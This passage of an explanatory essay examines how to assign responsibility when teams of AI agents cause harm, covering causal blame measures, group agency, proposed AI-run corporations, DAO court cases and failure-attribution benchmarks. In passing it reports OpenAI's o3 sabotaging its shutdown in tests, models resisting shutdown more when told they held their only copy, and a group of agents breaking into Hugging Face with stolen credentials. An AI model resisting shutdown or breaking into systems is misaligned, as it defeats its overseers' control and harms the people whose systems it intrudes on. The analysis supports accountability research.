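Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, simulated an AI system and a clinician treating a patient with sepsis. The treatment failed, but it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation at one step. About 46% of this effect comes from how the AI and the clinician would have acted later, and the rest from changes in the patient's condition. The researchers use the Shapley value to divide that 46% between the AI and the clinician. Because the effect depends partly on what both would have done later, it would be misleading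 to attribute the whole 82% to one bad recommendation.

Sequences of decisions can also make a more determined wrongdoer look less responsible. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives the example of an assassin who poisons a victim's water. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives the assassin a degree of responsibility of 1 if the assassin would have made only one attempt, but 1/2 if the assassin would have tried again after a failure, because two decisions would then have to change for the victim to survive. The formula would likewise lower the degree of responsibility of an AI agent that would have retried a blocked payment. The paper proposes a measure that does not count an agent's own backup attempts in its favour.

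The same paper criticises a widely used definition of cause with another story. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and the assassin, who is watching, poisons the wine instead. Under that definition, the bodyguard's choice was a cause of the death, although the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink had no antidote. The researchers propose a stricter definition that excludes it. In simulated card games, the stricter definition changed the players' degrees of responsibility by up to 50% to 112% in total, depending on how the researchers calculated them.

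A deeper problem is that a fair division of blame can discourage good work. Triantafyllou and colleagues proved in 2021 that no method can have all of these properties:

- the shares add up to the whole loss
- equal contributors get equal shares
- agents that make no difference get nothing
- an agent never gets more blame for choosing a way of working that leaves the team better off or no worse off, given what the others do.

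The Shapley value lacks the last property. Suppose a careless planner's errors cost a team $10,000 a month when its checker barely looks. A thorough checker would spend $5,000 on computing and cut the cost of errors to $4,000, so the team would lose $9,000 in total. A careful planner would make no errors, so the ideal team has a careful planner and a checker that barely looks, and loses nothing. With the careless planner, the checker's Shapley share is $500 if it barely looks and $2,500 if it is thorough, even though being thorough saves the team $1,000 a month.

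This happens because the Shapley value also counts how the checker would perform alongside a careful planner, where thorough checks waste money. An operator that trained the checker on its Shapley share would teach it to stop checking. The difference avoids this problem, but its values add up to the wrong total. The 2021 paper proposes a compromise, average participation, which usually leaves part of the loss unassigned and guarantees only a weaker version of the last property.

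Investigators also have to guess how agents would have behaved in situations that never arose. In the 2021 simulations, putting a best guess into the Shapley formula typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. The researchers suggest a safeguard named after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Under it, an agent should never get more blame than it would if the investigator knew all the facts. But as the uncertainty grows, more of the blame goes to nobody. That seems acceptable if the penalty is to retire an agent, but not if a victim is waiting for compensation.

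### The cost of testing every combination

To apply the "but for" test or calculate the difference, an investigator must rerun events about once for each agent, or several times for each if the results vary. An exact Shapley value requires the result for every group of agents, and each extra agent doubles the number of groups. Three agents form 8 groups, counting the empty one, and twenty form more than a million. For the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack, the number of groups has 211 digits. The degree of responsibility is also hard to calculate in general, because the investigator must find the smallest set of changes that would make an agent decisive.

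The usual solution is to sample some of the groups or orders at random. This works well for small teams, but not for measuring tiny shares. Suppose 700 agents contributed equally and in each order one agent's action decides the outcome. Each agent would be decisive in about one order in 700. An investigator would need around 70,000 random orders for each agent to be decisive about 100 times, and the estimates would still typically be off by about 10%.

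Researchers have found other shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues judged an exact Shapley calculation infeasible during training, so they averaged the influence of similar steps across different runs. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains agents to satisfy the properties that define the Shapley value instead of computing the formula, partly because learning the values of many groups tends to make training unstable. Methods that score single messages have a similar problem, because the computation they need grows with the length of the record and the number of messages, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes.

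If the agents are interchangeable, they all get equal shares of responsibility, so nobody needs to calculate each agent's share. But equal shares give the operator no reason to correct one agent rather than another.

### The comparison is a choice

The results in the invoice table depend on comparing each agent with one that did its job correctly. They change if the comparison is with an agent that did nothing. No money would move without the planner or the payer, but the payment would still go through without the checker, unless the payer waits for approval. In version A, the planner and the payer would then each have a Shapley share of $45,000 and the checker would have none, even though the payer did its job and the checker failed at its only job.

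Researchers have used several defaults. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) compares the actual result with roughly what would have happened if the agent "had never existed". *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* uses the agent's average action instead. Foerster and colleagues say a default can be hard to choose, which is partly why they average over what the agent might have done.

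That average works well for training but badly for assigning blame, because an agent that makes a mistake more often gets less blame each time. If a planner enters the wrong number 95% of the time and a checker misses the error, the planner's average result is a loss of $85,500. The actual loss of $90,000 is only $4,500 worse than that, so the planner's share of the blame is $4,500. A planner that makes the same mistake 5% of the time has an average loss of $4,500, so its share is $85,500.

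Removing an agent has a different drawback. Chen and colleagues show that deleting a message changes what every later agent reads, so the test is run on a different team from the one that failed. Repeating the test does not remove this bias.

An agent's degree of responsibility also depends on how an investigator describes the events. Chockler and Halpern imagine that Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 if the description includes only who threw, and it can be 1 if the description also includes whose rock hit. The agent that founded the Hugging Face message board is in a similar position to Suzy, since another agent would probably have founded one soon afterwards.

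For harm, the best default to compare an agent's action with is usually what the agent should have done, which is close to how courts judge negligence. The operator of a single team can write down in advance what each agent should do. This is much harder when the agents of two competitors collude on price, because the two companies never agreed on what their agents should do.

### A causal share is not blame

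Even a perfect measure of causation leaves out most of what people mean by blame. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes a driver who braked at a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry. He was obeying the law, but he counts as a cause under the "but for" test, just as the lorry driver does, because the crash would not have happened if he had driven on.

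In the example with three firms, the court assigned the firms 50%, 30% and 20% of the fault for the $90,000 payment. If any one of the three agents could have prevented the loss by doing its job, each has a Shapley share of $30,000. The court's division is different because courts also consider how careless each firm was.

Blame also depends on what an agent knew. Chockler and Halpern describe a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. They define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it should have expected before it acted, which is 1/10 for every marksman if each rifle was equally likely to have the live bullets. They add that a lawyer might ask what the agent ought to have known instead of what it did know. Neither measure depends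 on the agent's intentions or what else it could have done.

Dastani and Yazdanpanah make a similar point by extending their example of the self-driving car whose view is blocked. They add a second self-driving car that can see the pedestrian. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each car a degree of responsibility of 1/2, regardless of what it knew. If the second car hits her without having warned the first, Dastani and Yazdanpanah consider the second car solely responsible.

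These objections matter little to an operator that only wants to know which agent to retrain, but they matter more if someone uses the same numbers to divide damages or to give an agent a bad record that follows it to other jobs.

In some cases, no individual agent may be responsible. Dastani and Yazdanpanah describe an approach that assigns responsibility to the smallest group that could have prevented the harm, whatever everyone else did. In version A, the planner and the checker each count as such a group, because either could have prevented the harm alone. In version B, the planner and the payer could have saved the money only by acting together, so under this approach they are responsible as a pair but not individually.

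## The view that the group should answer as a single body

Treating the planner and the payer as one body goes much further than holding them responsible as a pair, because a pair has no views or property of its own. Some philosophers think certain groups have views of their own and can be responsible for things no member is responsible for. Some lawyers think groups of AI agents should be able to own property and be sued, as companies can. A group could need either kind of standing without the other.

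### When a group is an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out the best-known account in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They hold that an agent has some picture of how things are, has some goals, and can act on that picture to pursue those goals. A company can meet these conditions, because it can forecast next year's sales, aim for a profit and close a factory even if its directors disagree about all three.

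List (2021) argues for taking such descriptions literally in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. Economists explain what firms do by treating each firm as a single decision-maker, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. If nobody can explain a group's behaviour well without assuming it has goals, that is a provisional reason to believe it has them, and physicists believe in electromagnetic fields for much the same reason.

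Cooperation alone does not make a group an agent. When workers go on strike, List thinks, the agents are still the individual workers, even though they act together. The philosopher Stephanie Collins similarly distinguishes groups that have a procedure for making decisions from coalitions, which have only a shared goal, and from diffuse groups, which have neither.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face look more like a coalition than a single agent. They had some rules but no settled way to make decisions as a group. The attack can also be explained without a group goal, since nearly all of the agents seem to have wanted information about the scorer for themselves. Agents that happen to push up a price in the same market are a diffuse group. A team with an orchestrator or a voting rule is much more plausibly a single agent.

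List also argues that a group agent is already a kind of artificial intelligence, one that runs on people instead of chips. If a company can be an agent without a brain, he sees no reason in principle why software could not be one too. His examples are single systems, such as self-driving cars, but the argument should also apply to a company-like body whose members are all software.

### Three agents that oppose a payment and make it

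Suppose the company in the invoice case replaces its checker with three agents that vote. The company pays an invoice only if it is genuine, due and correctly addressed, and the agents vote on each condition separately. One invoice divides them like this:

| | Genuine? | Due? | Correctly addressed? | Would pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
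| Agent C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Group | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes |

Each agent rejects a different condition, so each would refuse to pay if it decided alone, and a direct vote on the payment would fail 3–0. But when the agents vote on each condition separately, every condition passes 2–1, so the group pays.

The company cannot fix this by taking a majority vote on all four questions, because the group would then conclude that the invoice meets every condition for payment and also that it should not be paid. To be consistent, the group must sometimes give an answer that most of its members reject. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can treat all members alike, treat all questions alike and still give complete and consistent answers whatever the members believe.

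This is why List thinks that we cannot determine a group's view on each question simply from its members' views on that question. Here, the decision to pay belongs to the group, not to any of the agents.

### Who is responsible for the vote

Suppose the invoice turns out to be fake and the company loses $90,000. Agent A spotted the fake. B and C missed it, but both can say they opposed paying. Braham and van Hees, whose conditions for blame Dastani and Yazdanpanah adopt, use the term "responsibility void" for a case in which no member of a committee is responsible for its decision.

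The void exists even though all three agents were causes of the payment. Every "yes" in the table was decisive, so each agent passes the "but for" test. Even A could have blocked the payment by voting that the invoice was not due. But A believed that it was due, so it would have had to lie. That is hardly a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise, and an operator that penalised A for not lying would train its agents to misreport what they find.

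B and C are in a weaker position because they were wrong about the question that mattered, and if they were careless, they can answer for that. There is a void only if their mistakes were reasonable, so it is rarer than it appears from the table.

One reply is that whoever chose the voting rule should answer. List agrees that people can be responsible for what a group does if they designed it, authorised it or knowingly carried out its decisions. He says the same of the designers, owners and operators of AI systems. But he denies that their shares of responsibility must add up to what a single person would have had for doing the same thing.

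The voting rule shows how a gap could remain. Suppose each agent judges each condition correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. If the group votes on each condition separately, it pays about 92% of the invoices it should pay. If it votes directly on the payment, it pays only about 82%, because an agent that misjudges any one condition will vote against a good invoice. But the group also pays more bad invoices when it votes on each condition, about 2.6% of those that fail exactly one condition, compared with 1.9% under a direct vote. A careful company could reasonably choose either rule and would still sometimes lose money.

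Still, the company could easily have told the software to alert a person whenever the group was about to make a payment that most of its members opposed, so it would be hard to argue that nobody was at fault. Many other supposed gaps in responsibility for groups of AI agents will probably also turn out to involve a designer who could have anticipated the problem.

Some disasters are hard to trace to anyone's decision. List borrows Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had been sloppy at every level, but the courts did not hold anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List thinks that holding the company itself responsible, with penalties aimed at its assets or its permission to operate, might have prevented this gap in responsibility.

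### Whether a group of machines can deserve blame

The wish to fill a gap in responsibility does not prove that anyone can fill it. List points out that a hurricane can do enormous damage for which no human is responsible, yet the hurricane is not responsible either. For a group to be responsible, he argues, it must be able to judge right from wrong and act on its judgment, have the information it needs to do so, and have control over its choice.

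Well-run companies can arguably meet these conditions. A company with an ethics committee can hear an objection, recognize that it is a good one and change course. Pettit calls such a body "conversable", meaning that one can reason with it.

The group that attacked Hugging Face was conversable at least once, when an agent dropped its plan for a manipulative email because another objected. But ethical objections to the break-in itself did not stop it, so the dropped email is weak evidence that the group could be held back by ethical objections when the harm was serious.

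Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä raise a deeper objection in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). They argue that even a robot with every ability a moral agent needs would not be responsible, because its makers gave it its values. If a manipulator implanted values in a person, that person would not be fully responsible for acting on them, and they think the robot is in the same position. They argue from a parallel between robots and human groups, and also consider groups that combine the two.

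List would reply that parents also shape their children, and we don't usually hold them responsible for what their children do as adults. The comparison is limited because children gradually become able to question what their parents taught them. A developer can also retrain a model much faster than parents can change a child, which is a good reason to keep some of the blame with the developer.

The dispute matters for deciding whether a group deserves blame, but it matters much less to the company that lost $90,000. Courts were already making companies pay their debts while philosophers still disagreed about whether companies have minds.

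### What a company has that a group of agents lacks

A company owns property, signs contracts and appears in court under its own name. It remains the same company even if all its staff and shareholders change. Someone it has harmed can often sue it without finding out which employee made the mistake. Its owners usually have limited liability, so if the company cannot pay, they lose at most what they invested.

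Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose company law as a model for groups of AI agents. They point out that it avoids dividing responsibility for an outcome among many contributors by holding the firm liable as a single entity, rather than its individual employees. They think lawyers and engineers could create similar structures for groups of agents.

The comparison with companies is slightly imperfect, because an employee who injures someone is usually liable as well as the employer. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that if a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be absurd if the law could reach only Walmart, since the employee knew of the plan and could have prevented the killings by not committing them. Company law therefore works partly because the law can also punish people inside the company, and a group of AI agents has no such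 people.

Tomašev and colleagues add two mechanisms that companies don't have. Every agent in a market would carry an unforgeable digital identity tied to its legal owner, and so would any agent it created. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would have to deposit a bond. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the bond would go to the victim or to an insurance pool.

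The bond would pay victims faster than a lawsuit, but only if the overseer could tell which agent was at fault, which is the problem the company model was supposed to avoid. A bond that the whole team deposited, and lost whenever the team caused harm, would fit the model better.

### A company run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues have worked out the most detailed proposal for a legal body of this kind. They begin with a story set in 2030, in which a man lets an AI agent improve his home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model, sends out cheap open-source agents and exchanges data with an outside service. Three months later, FBI agents tell the man that his home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

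Assigning responsibility requires knowing which human stands behind each agent, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, and which software should count as one agent with one set of goals, which they call thick identity.

They explain why thick identity matters with a story about twins. Whenever Anna or Betty misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But if the twins want the same things and don't mind which twin gets them, punishing only one won't work either, because the other can carry on. Penalties work only if they fall on everyone who shares the goal and nobody else.

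It is hard to know which kind of twins two copies of a model resemble. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the machine held their only copy, those that already resisted shutdown did so more often. This suggests that some models behave as though a surviving copy partly makes up for being switched off, so shutting down one copy may deter less than it seems.

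Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid the question by creating the "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation. Humans would own it, and the public register would name them. AI agents would run it. It would work like this:

- The government issues a secret digital key to the A-corp, and its owner gives the key to an AI manager.
- The manager can issue limited permissions to other agents. One might be able to inspect a network but not change it, and another to spend up to $100.
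- Anyone dealing with an agent checks its permission against the register, much as a browser checks that a website is genuine.
- Any action that carries the A-corp's credentials counts as the A-corp's own. It cannot escape liability by arguing that one of its agents went too far.

In the invoice case, the planner, the checker and the payer would all work for one A-corp, which the victim would sue. It would be up to the A-corp to work out which agent made the mistake.

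Arbel and colleagues expect this to produce thick identity without anyone having to look for it. AI agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. Its manager would therefore have good reason to share control only with agents it trusted, and to stop them from doing anything that might get the A-corp sued. Managers that chose badly would run out of money, and the surviving A-corps would be those whose agents worked toward the same goals.

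This is ingenious, but it assumes that agents can get resources only by legal means. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were partly trying to get credentials or computers. The threat of losing its budget is a weaker deterrent to an agent that can steal computing power. Competition would also favour A-corps that are good at keeping their resources, including those that are good at not getting caught.

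Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would not be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check its credentials and people buying illegal goods would rather not check. They want the law eventually to require registration for AI agents that take significant actions in public, and to penalise businesses that deal with unregistered ones. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* also proposes a register. It would offer limited liability to encourage people to register, and they could lose that protection if they abused it.

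### Argentina tries it, and hesitates

Software may be able to gain legal personality through an existing kind of company. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2021) describes how law professor Shawn Bayern showed in 2014 that anyone can give a computer program legal personality by putting it in control of a limited liability company. LoPucki saw this as a danger and, according to Arbel and colleagues, argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful for crime.

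Argentina's government, by contrast, sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 to create "automated companies" that AI agents could run entirely. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that this would hand AI a master key to the financial, economic and political system.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib responded to the bill in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). They liked the rule that an automated company would answer with its assets for harm its agents cause. But for identification, the bill required little more than a statement in the company's charter and the word "Automatizada" in its name. It had no register of keys and did not require the company to disclose its real owners, so a victim might never find out which company's agents had caused the harm.

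The government then backed down. On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads its bloc in the Senate, announced that automated companies would need a person or legal entity to answer for them, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). She said she wanted to prevent a disaster for which nobody was responsible. The final wording was still under discussion.

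This moves the bill most of the way back to the view that the operator should answer. But a "legal entity" can be another company, and if an automated company can name a shell company with no assets as the party that answers for it, the change will achieve very little.

### What courts did with organisations run by software

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is the closest thing to an unregistered group of agents that courts have dealt with. Its members vote with digital tokens, and software carries out many of the decisions. Some DAOs never registered as companies. Three cases in California's federal courts suggest that people can still sue them, which had been unclear.

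In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US financial regulator, accused a DAO of offering leveraged trading without registering. The founders had run the service through an ordinary company. According to the regulator, they then handed control to the DAO partly to put the service beyond the reach of the law. The regulator counted everyone who had voted with their tokens as a member of the DAO.

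Judge William Orrick ruled in December 2022 that the regulator could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group that acts together without forming a company. He had let the regulator deliver the court papers through a help chat box and an online forum, but he also told it to serve the two founders because they held tokens. The DAO never responded, and in June 2023 he ordered it to pay a $643,542 penalty and shut down its website.

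*Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* concerned the same service under its earlier name. A hacker had tricked one of its developers and stolen about $55 million, and users who lost about $1.7 million sued for negligence. In March 2023 Judge Larry Burns allowed the negligence claim to continue against several alleged token holders. He found it plausible that the DAO was a general partnership, the usual legal term for people who run a business together for profit without registering it. The tokens gave their holders a say in how the DAO was run and what it did with its money, so holding them was enough, at that stage of the case, to treat someone as a partner.

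In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, Samuels, an investor who had lost money on Lido DAO's tokens, claimed that the DAO had sold them illegally. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria also found it plausible that the DAO was a general partnership. He rejected the argument that it was only software, because people appeared to be running it. He let the claims continue against three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, which had allegedly taken a meaningful part in governing the DAO. He dismissed the claims against a fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had not alleged enough about its involvement.

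So membership depended on voting in the regulator's case, on holding tokens in *Sarcuni* and on real involvement in *Samuels*. None of these tests was settled at a trial, since the Ooki judgment was a default and the other two rulings only decided whether the claims could go ahead. But the answer matters, because each partner can be liable for all of the partnership's debts.

An AI agent cannot be a partner, because it is not a legal person, but its operator can. If five companies pool their trading agents and share the profits, a court might well call the companies partners even if they never signed anything. This would be much harder to argue about fifty companies whose agents meet on a message board, since those companies share no business. If courts follow *Samuels*, a company whose agent joined the group for a few minutes would have a better defence than one whose agent gave the orders.

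The cases also give companies that pool their agents a good reason to put them in a registered body, since the companies could otherwise be treated as partners. Wyoming and Tennessee let DAOs register as legal entities, which can protect members from unlimited liability but may leave the victim with less to collect.

### A body with nothing to pay

If the A-corp that handles the invoices owns only $20,000, the victim wins its case, collects $20,000 and loses the other $70,000. The victim might have recovered the full $90,000 by suing the firm that owns the A-corp, but limited liability now protects that firm.

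The economist Steven Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that someone who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to prevent it or to avoid risky activities. For example, suppose a group of agents has a 10% chance each year of causing $1 million of harm, and a $20,000 safeguard would remove the risk. The safeguard is worth buying because it prevents an average of $100,000 of harm a year. But if the group's legal body owns only $50,000, its expected loss without the safeguard is only $5,000 a year, so it does better financially to take the risk.

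One solution is to require a minimum amount of capital. In this example, the body would have reason to buy the safeguard if it had to keep more than $200,000, because the safeguard costs 10% of that amount. Full compensation would take $1 million, so a rule strict enough to make the agents careful may still leave victims with most of the loss.

Pearson says in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that capital can restrain an AI agent only if the agent has a lasting identity, values money highly, and has assets that the legal system can threaten. An agent that will stop running tonight fails the first condition. An A-corp's manager could give the riskiest work to a second A-corp that was nearly bankrupt, much as the recruiters in the July attack sought out agents with little budget left.

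Human owners have done this too. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi from William Carlton's fleet injured a pedestrian in New York. Carlton had allegedly divided the fleet among ten companies, each with only two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this alone was not enough to make him pay personally.

Arbel and colleagues cite Walkovszky's case when listing existing rules that could make an A-corp's owners liable. Courts can sometimes ignore limited liability, which is called piercing the corporate veil, if the owners have mixed the company's money with their own or used the company for fraud. Owners can also be liable for their own negligence. But the outcome for Walkovszky suggests that victims should not count on courts to pierce the veil. Arbel and colleagues are willing to let courts pierce it more readily, or to remove limited liability altogether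 if it works badly. They also acknowledge that an owner might take all of an A-corp's money as dividends and close it down. The law lets creditors reverse some such transfers if they find out in time.

Compulsory insurance would often be better than a capital requirement. An insurer that covered the whole $1 million would charge at least $100,000 a year without the safeguard and much less with it, so the body would buy the safeguard to save on the premium. List and Tomašev and colleagues both suggest insurance for similar reasons. It must be compulsory because a body with $50,000 would never choose to pay $100,000 to insure against a loss that would mostly fall on others. It also works only if the insurer can estimate how risky the group is and check that the safeguard is switched on. For a new group of agents that nobody has seen working together, the estimate may be little more than a guess.

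### Groups that copy themselves or dissolve

A company has a definite membership, at least on paper, but a group of AI agents can double in size in a minute, swap one model for another or disappear when its task ends. Arbel and colleagues compare this to the ship of Theseus, whose planks were replaced one by one until none of the originals remained. They also ask which copy is the original when an agent splits in two, and whether an outsider could tell if the two copies still share a goal.

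Registration gives these questions a simple answer, at least in law. The body is whatever is on the register, and an action counts as the body's if the agent used the body's key. If the planner makes a hundred copies of itself, they all work for the same A-corp and draw on the same money. If all of them stop running, the A-corp still exists and still owes the victim. This is an advantage over trying to punish the agents, which may no longer exist by the time the case reaches court.

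But the key identifies only the actions an agent takes openly on the A-corp's behalf. A public register might have shown which company an agent worked for if the agent had requested access openly, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face used stolen credentials. Investigators needed private transcripts to tell those agents apart, and a register would not have replaced them.

The boundary may also be in the wrong place. A register groups agents that share an owner and a budget, but a harmful group consists of whichever agents combined to cause the harm. If the agents of fifty A-corps together crash a market, the register lists fifty bodies, and each can argue that the crash would have happened without it. The victim then needs joint and several liability, just as if fifty ordinary companies had run the agents. A single body made up of all fifty for this one case would have no money or manager,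 and would not have existed before the crash.

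## Whether a failure can be traced to the agent that caused it

A register might show which company an agent belongs to, but not which agent caused the harm. The view that each agent should answer for its own part depends on finding that out.

Researchers call this task failure attribution. To test a method, they collect logs that record step by step what each agent did in failed runs. People read each log and mark the responsible agent and the step at which it went wrong. Researchers then run the method on the unmarked logs and check whether it identifies the same agent and step. Identifying the step is harder than identifying the agent, because one agent may act dozens of times in a run.

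### The first test

The best-known test, Who&When, appeared in 2025 and contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems of language-model agents. Of these logs, 126 come from teams that software assembled, and they average about nine steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team that people designed, and average about 29 steps. The agents were doing research tasks such as finding facts on the web.

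One study tested three ways of using a language model to find which agent caused a failure and at which step. The first gave the model the whole log at once. The second showed it the log one step at a time and asked at each step whether this was the mistake. The third asked which half of the log contained the mistake, then halved that part again until one step remained. The best methods identified the correct agent in 53.5% of cases and the correct step in 14.2%.

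On the short logs, the three methods did worse than random guessing at finding the step. They scored between 15.9% and 17.8%, while Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, put random guessing at 19.1%. All three methods beat guessing on the long logs, where guessing finds the step only 4.2% of the time, but none reached 7%.

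### Newer models and better methods

Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five recent commercial models on Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step in 52% of the short logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39% of the long ones. Claude Opus 5 identified the right agent in 82% of the long logs.

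The samples are small. The percentages imply that the researchers used 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on the long logs, 39% to 36%, is a difference of one log. The logs and their labels have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

A better method can help as much as a better model. Liao and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a much older model, a procedure for tracing failures. The model finds the step at which the failure became visible, then works backwards through the steps that supplied information to it, noting where each error entered, spread or was corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating something that isn't working. It then picks at most four suspect steps and assesses whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.

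This procedure found the exact step in 50.0% of the short logs and 32.8% of the long ones. When GPT-4o picked the suspects without tracing how errors spread, the figures fell to 29.4% and 19.0%. Three newer open models did worse than GPT-4o with the same procedure, so the procedure may partly suit the model the researchers designed it for.

Some models' internal activity may also contain information about a failure that is missing from their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple program, called a probe, to read the internal activity of small open models while they processed a log. When asked, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 picked the step that caused the failure in at most 14% of the short logs, but a probe of the same model found it in 48%. Unlike the model, the probe was trained on labelled logs, so some of the gain may come from learning the labellers' habits.

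### What fuller logs add

The Who&When logs record what each agent produced but not everything it was given. In the invoice case, such a log would show that the checker approved the payment, but might not show whether it had received the invoice. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that the missing inputs make at least 21% of the Who&When failures impossible to attribute reliably.

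TraceElephant, a test built to measure the difference, contains 220 failures from three systems, including Magentic-One and a program that fixes software. Each failure's log includes the instructions and messages an agent received, the tools it used and a description of the system's structure. The test also includes the working systems, so an investigator can rerun a suspicious step.

With the full log, the best log-reading method identified the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. With outputs only, its accuracy fell to 54% for agents and 17% for steps. Rerunning parts of the system raised step accuracy to 33% and hardly changed agent accuracy. The log-reading method was also given the correct answer to each task. Without those answers, its accuracy with the full log was 59% for agents and 26% for steps. An invoice investigator would usually have the correct answer,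 because the company knows where the money should have gone.

Early mistakes were the hardest to find. For Magentic-One, the method located the right step in 52% of failures that began in the last third of a run, but in only 8% of those that began in the first third. A bad plan often looks reasonable until something goes wrong later. If investigators also miss early mistakes more often, they will tend to blame the agents that carry out work rather than the orchestrator that assigned it.

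### High scores on easier tests

Some recent methods have far higher reported scores, mostly on failures that researchers created on purpose. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 of these. To make each one, researchers replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, then inserted an error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that they kept only the cases in which the error turned success into failure. The advantage of this method is that the researchers know the cause of each failure because they inserted it.

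The disadvantage of planting errors is that they seem to be much easier to find than natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise the words and fragments of words that distinguish a faulty step from the others in the same run. It found the exact step in 90.9% of the planted failures they used from *Who&When Pro*. On TraceElephant, where the failures happened naturally, it found the exact step in 27.1%, even though the researchers trained it afresh on that test.

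Part of the gap comes from length, since the planted failures have about six steps to choose from, against 27 in TraceElephant. But the planted errors also seem to leave a recognisable mark in the text, because the program still found 86.8% of them after the researchers hid the words that carried the subject matter. It found 49.0% when tested on kinds of agent system absent from its training data, slightly fewer than it would have found by always choosing the last step.

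Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, report a similar drop. Their small model assesses each step using what came before and after it, and how the agent that took it behaved in the rest of the run. They trained it on 3,208 failures from a collection whose makers had planted some of the errors. It identified the right agent in 81.0% of 790 further failures from that collection, and the right step in 63.3%. On Who&When, without retraining, its accuracy was 45.7% for agents and 20.1% for steps.

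ASCon was more useful as an aid to another model. When Jiang and colleagues gave ASCon's predictions to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large model, its step accuracy on Who&When rose from 22.3% to 43.5%, and its agent accuracy rose from 58.7% to 67.4%.

The table compares the size of these effects.

| What changed | Test | Exact step before | Exact step after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full logs instead of outputs only | TraceElephant | 17% | 30% |
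| Rerunning parts of the system | TraceElephant | 30% | 33% |
| Newer models instead of GPT-4o | Who&When, short logs | 16–18% | 43–52% |
| A better procedure for GPT-4o | Who&When, short logs | 16–18% | 50% |
| Planted errors instead of natural ones | TraceElephant, then *Who&When Pro* | 27% | 91% |

The comparison of full logs with outputs only is the most trustworthy, because nothing else changed. Newer models and better procedures probably raise scores more, but those comparisons draw on different studies or samples. The biggest jump in scores comes from where the failures came from, not from better investigation, so a score above 80% or 90% means little unless the reader knows their source.

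Real tasks can also produce much longer logs than any of these. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 natural failures, averaging 156 steps, from tasks such as writing software and planning trips. The paper's own method did best, naming the right agent 51.1% of the time and the right step 24.1% of the time. Always blaming the role most often at fault in that kind of task would have named the right agent 40.3% of the time. On a sample of 200 failures, the same method using GPT-5.6 Sol named the right agent 64.5% of the time and the right step 30.0% of the time.

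### The planner or the checker

All these percentages measure agreement with labels, and the tests follow different rules about whom to blame.

Who&When attributes a failure to the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. This is the legal "but for" test with a tie-break that selects the first mistake when several meet the test. In version A of the invoice case, either the planner or the checker could have prevented the loss, but the planner acted first, so the failure is attributed to the planner.

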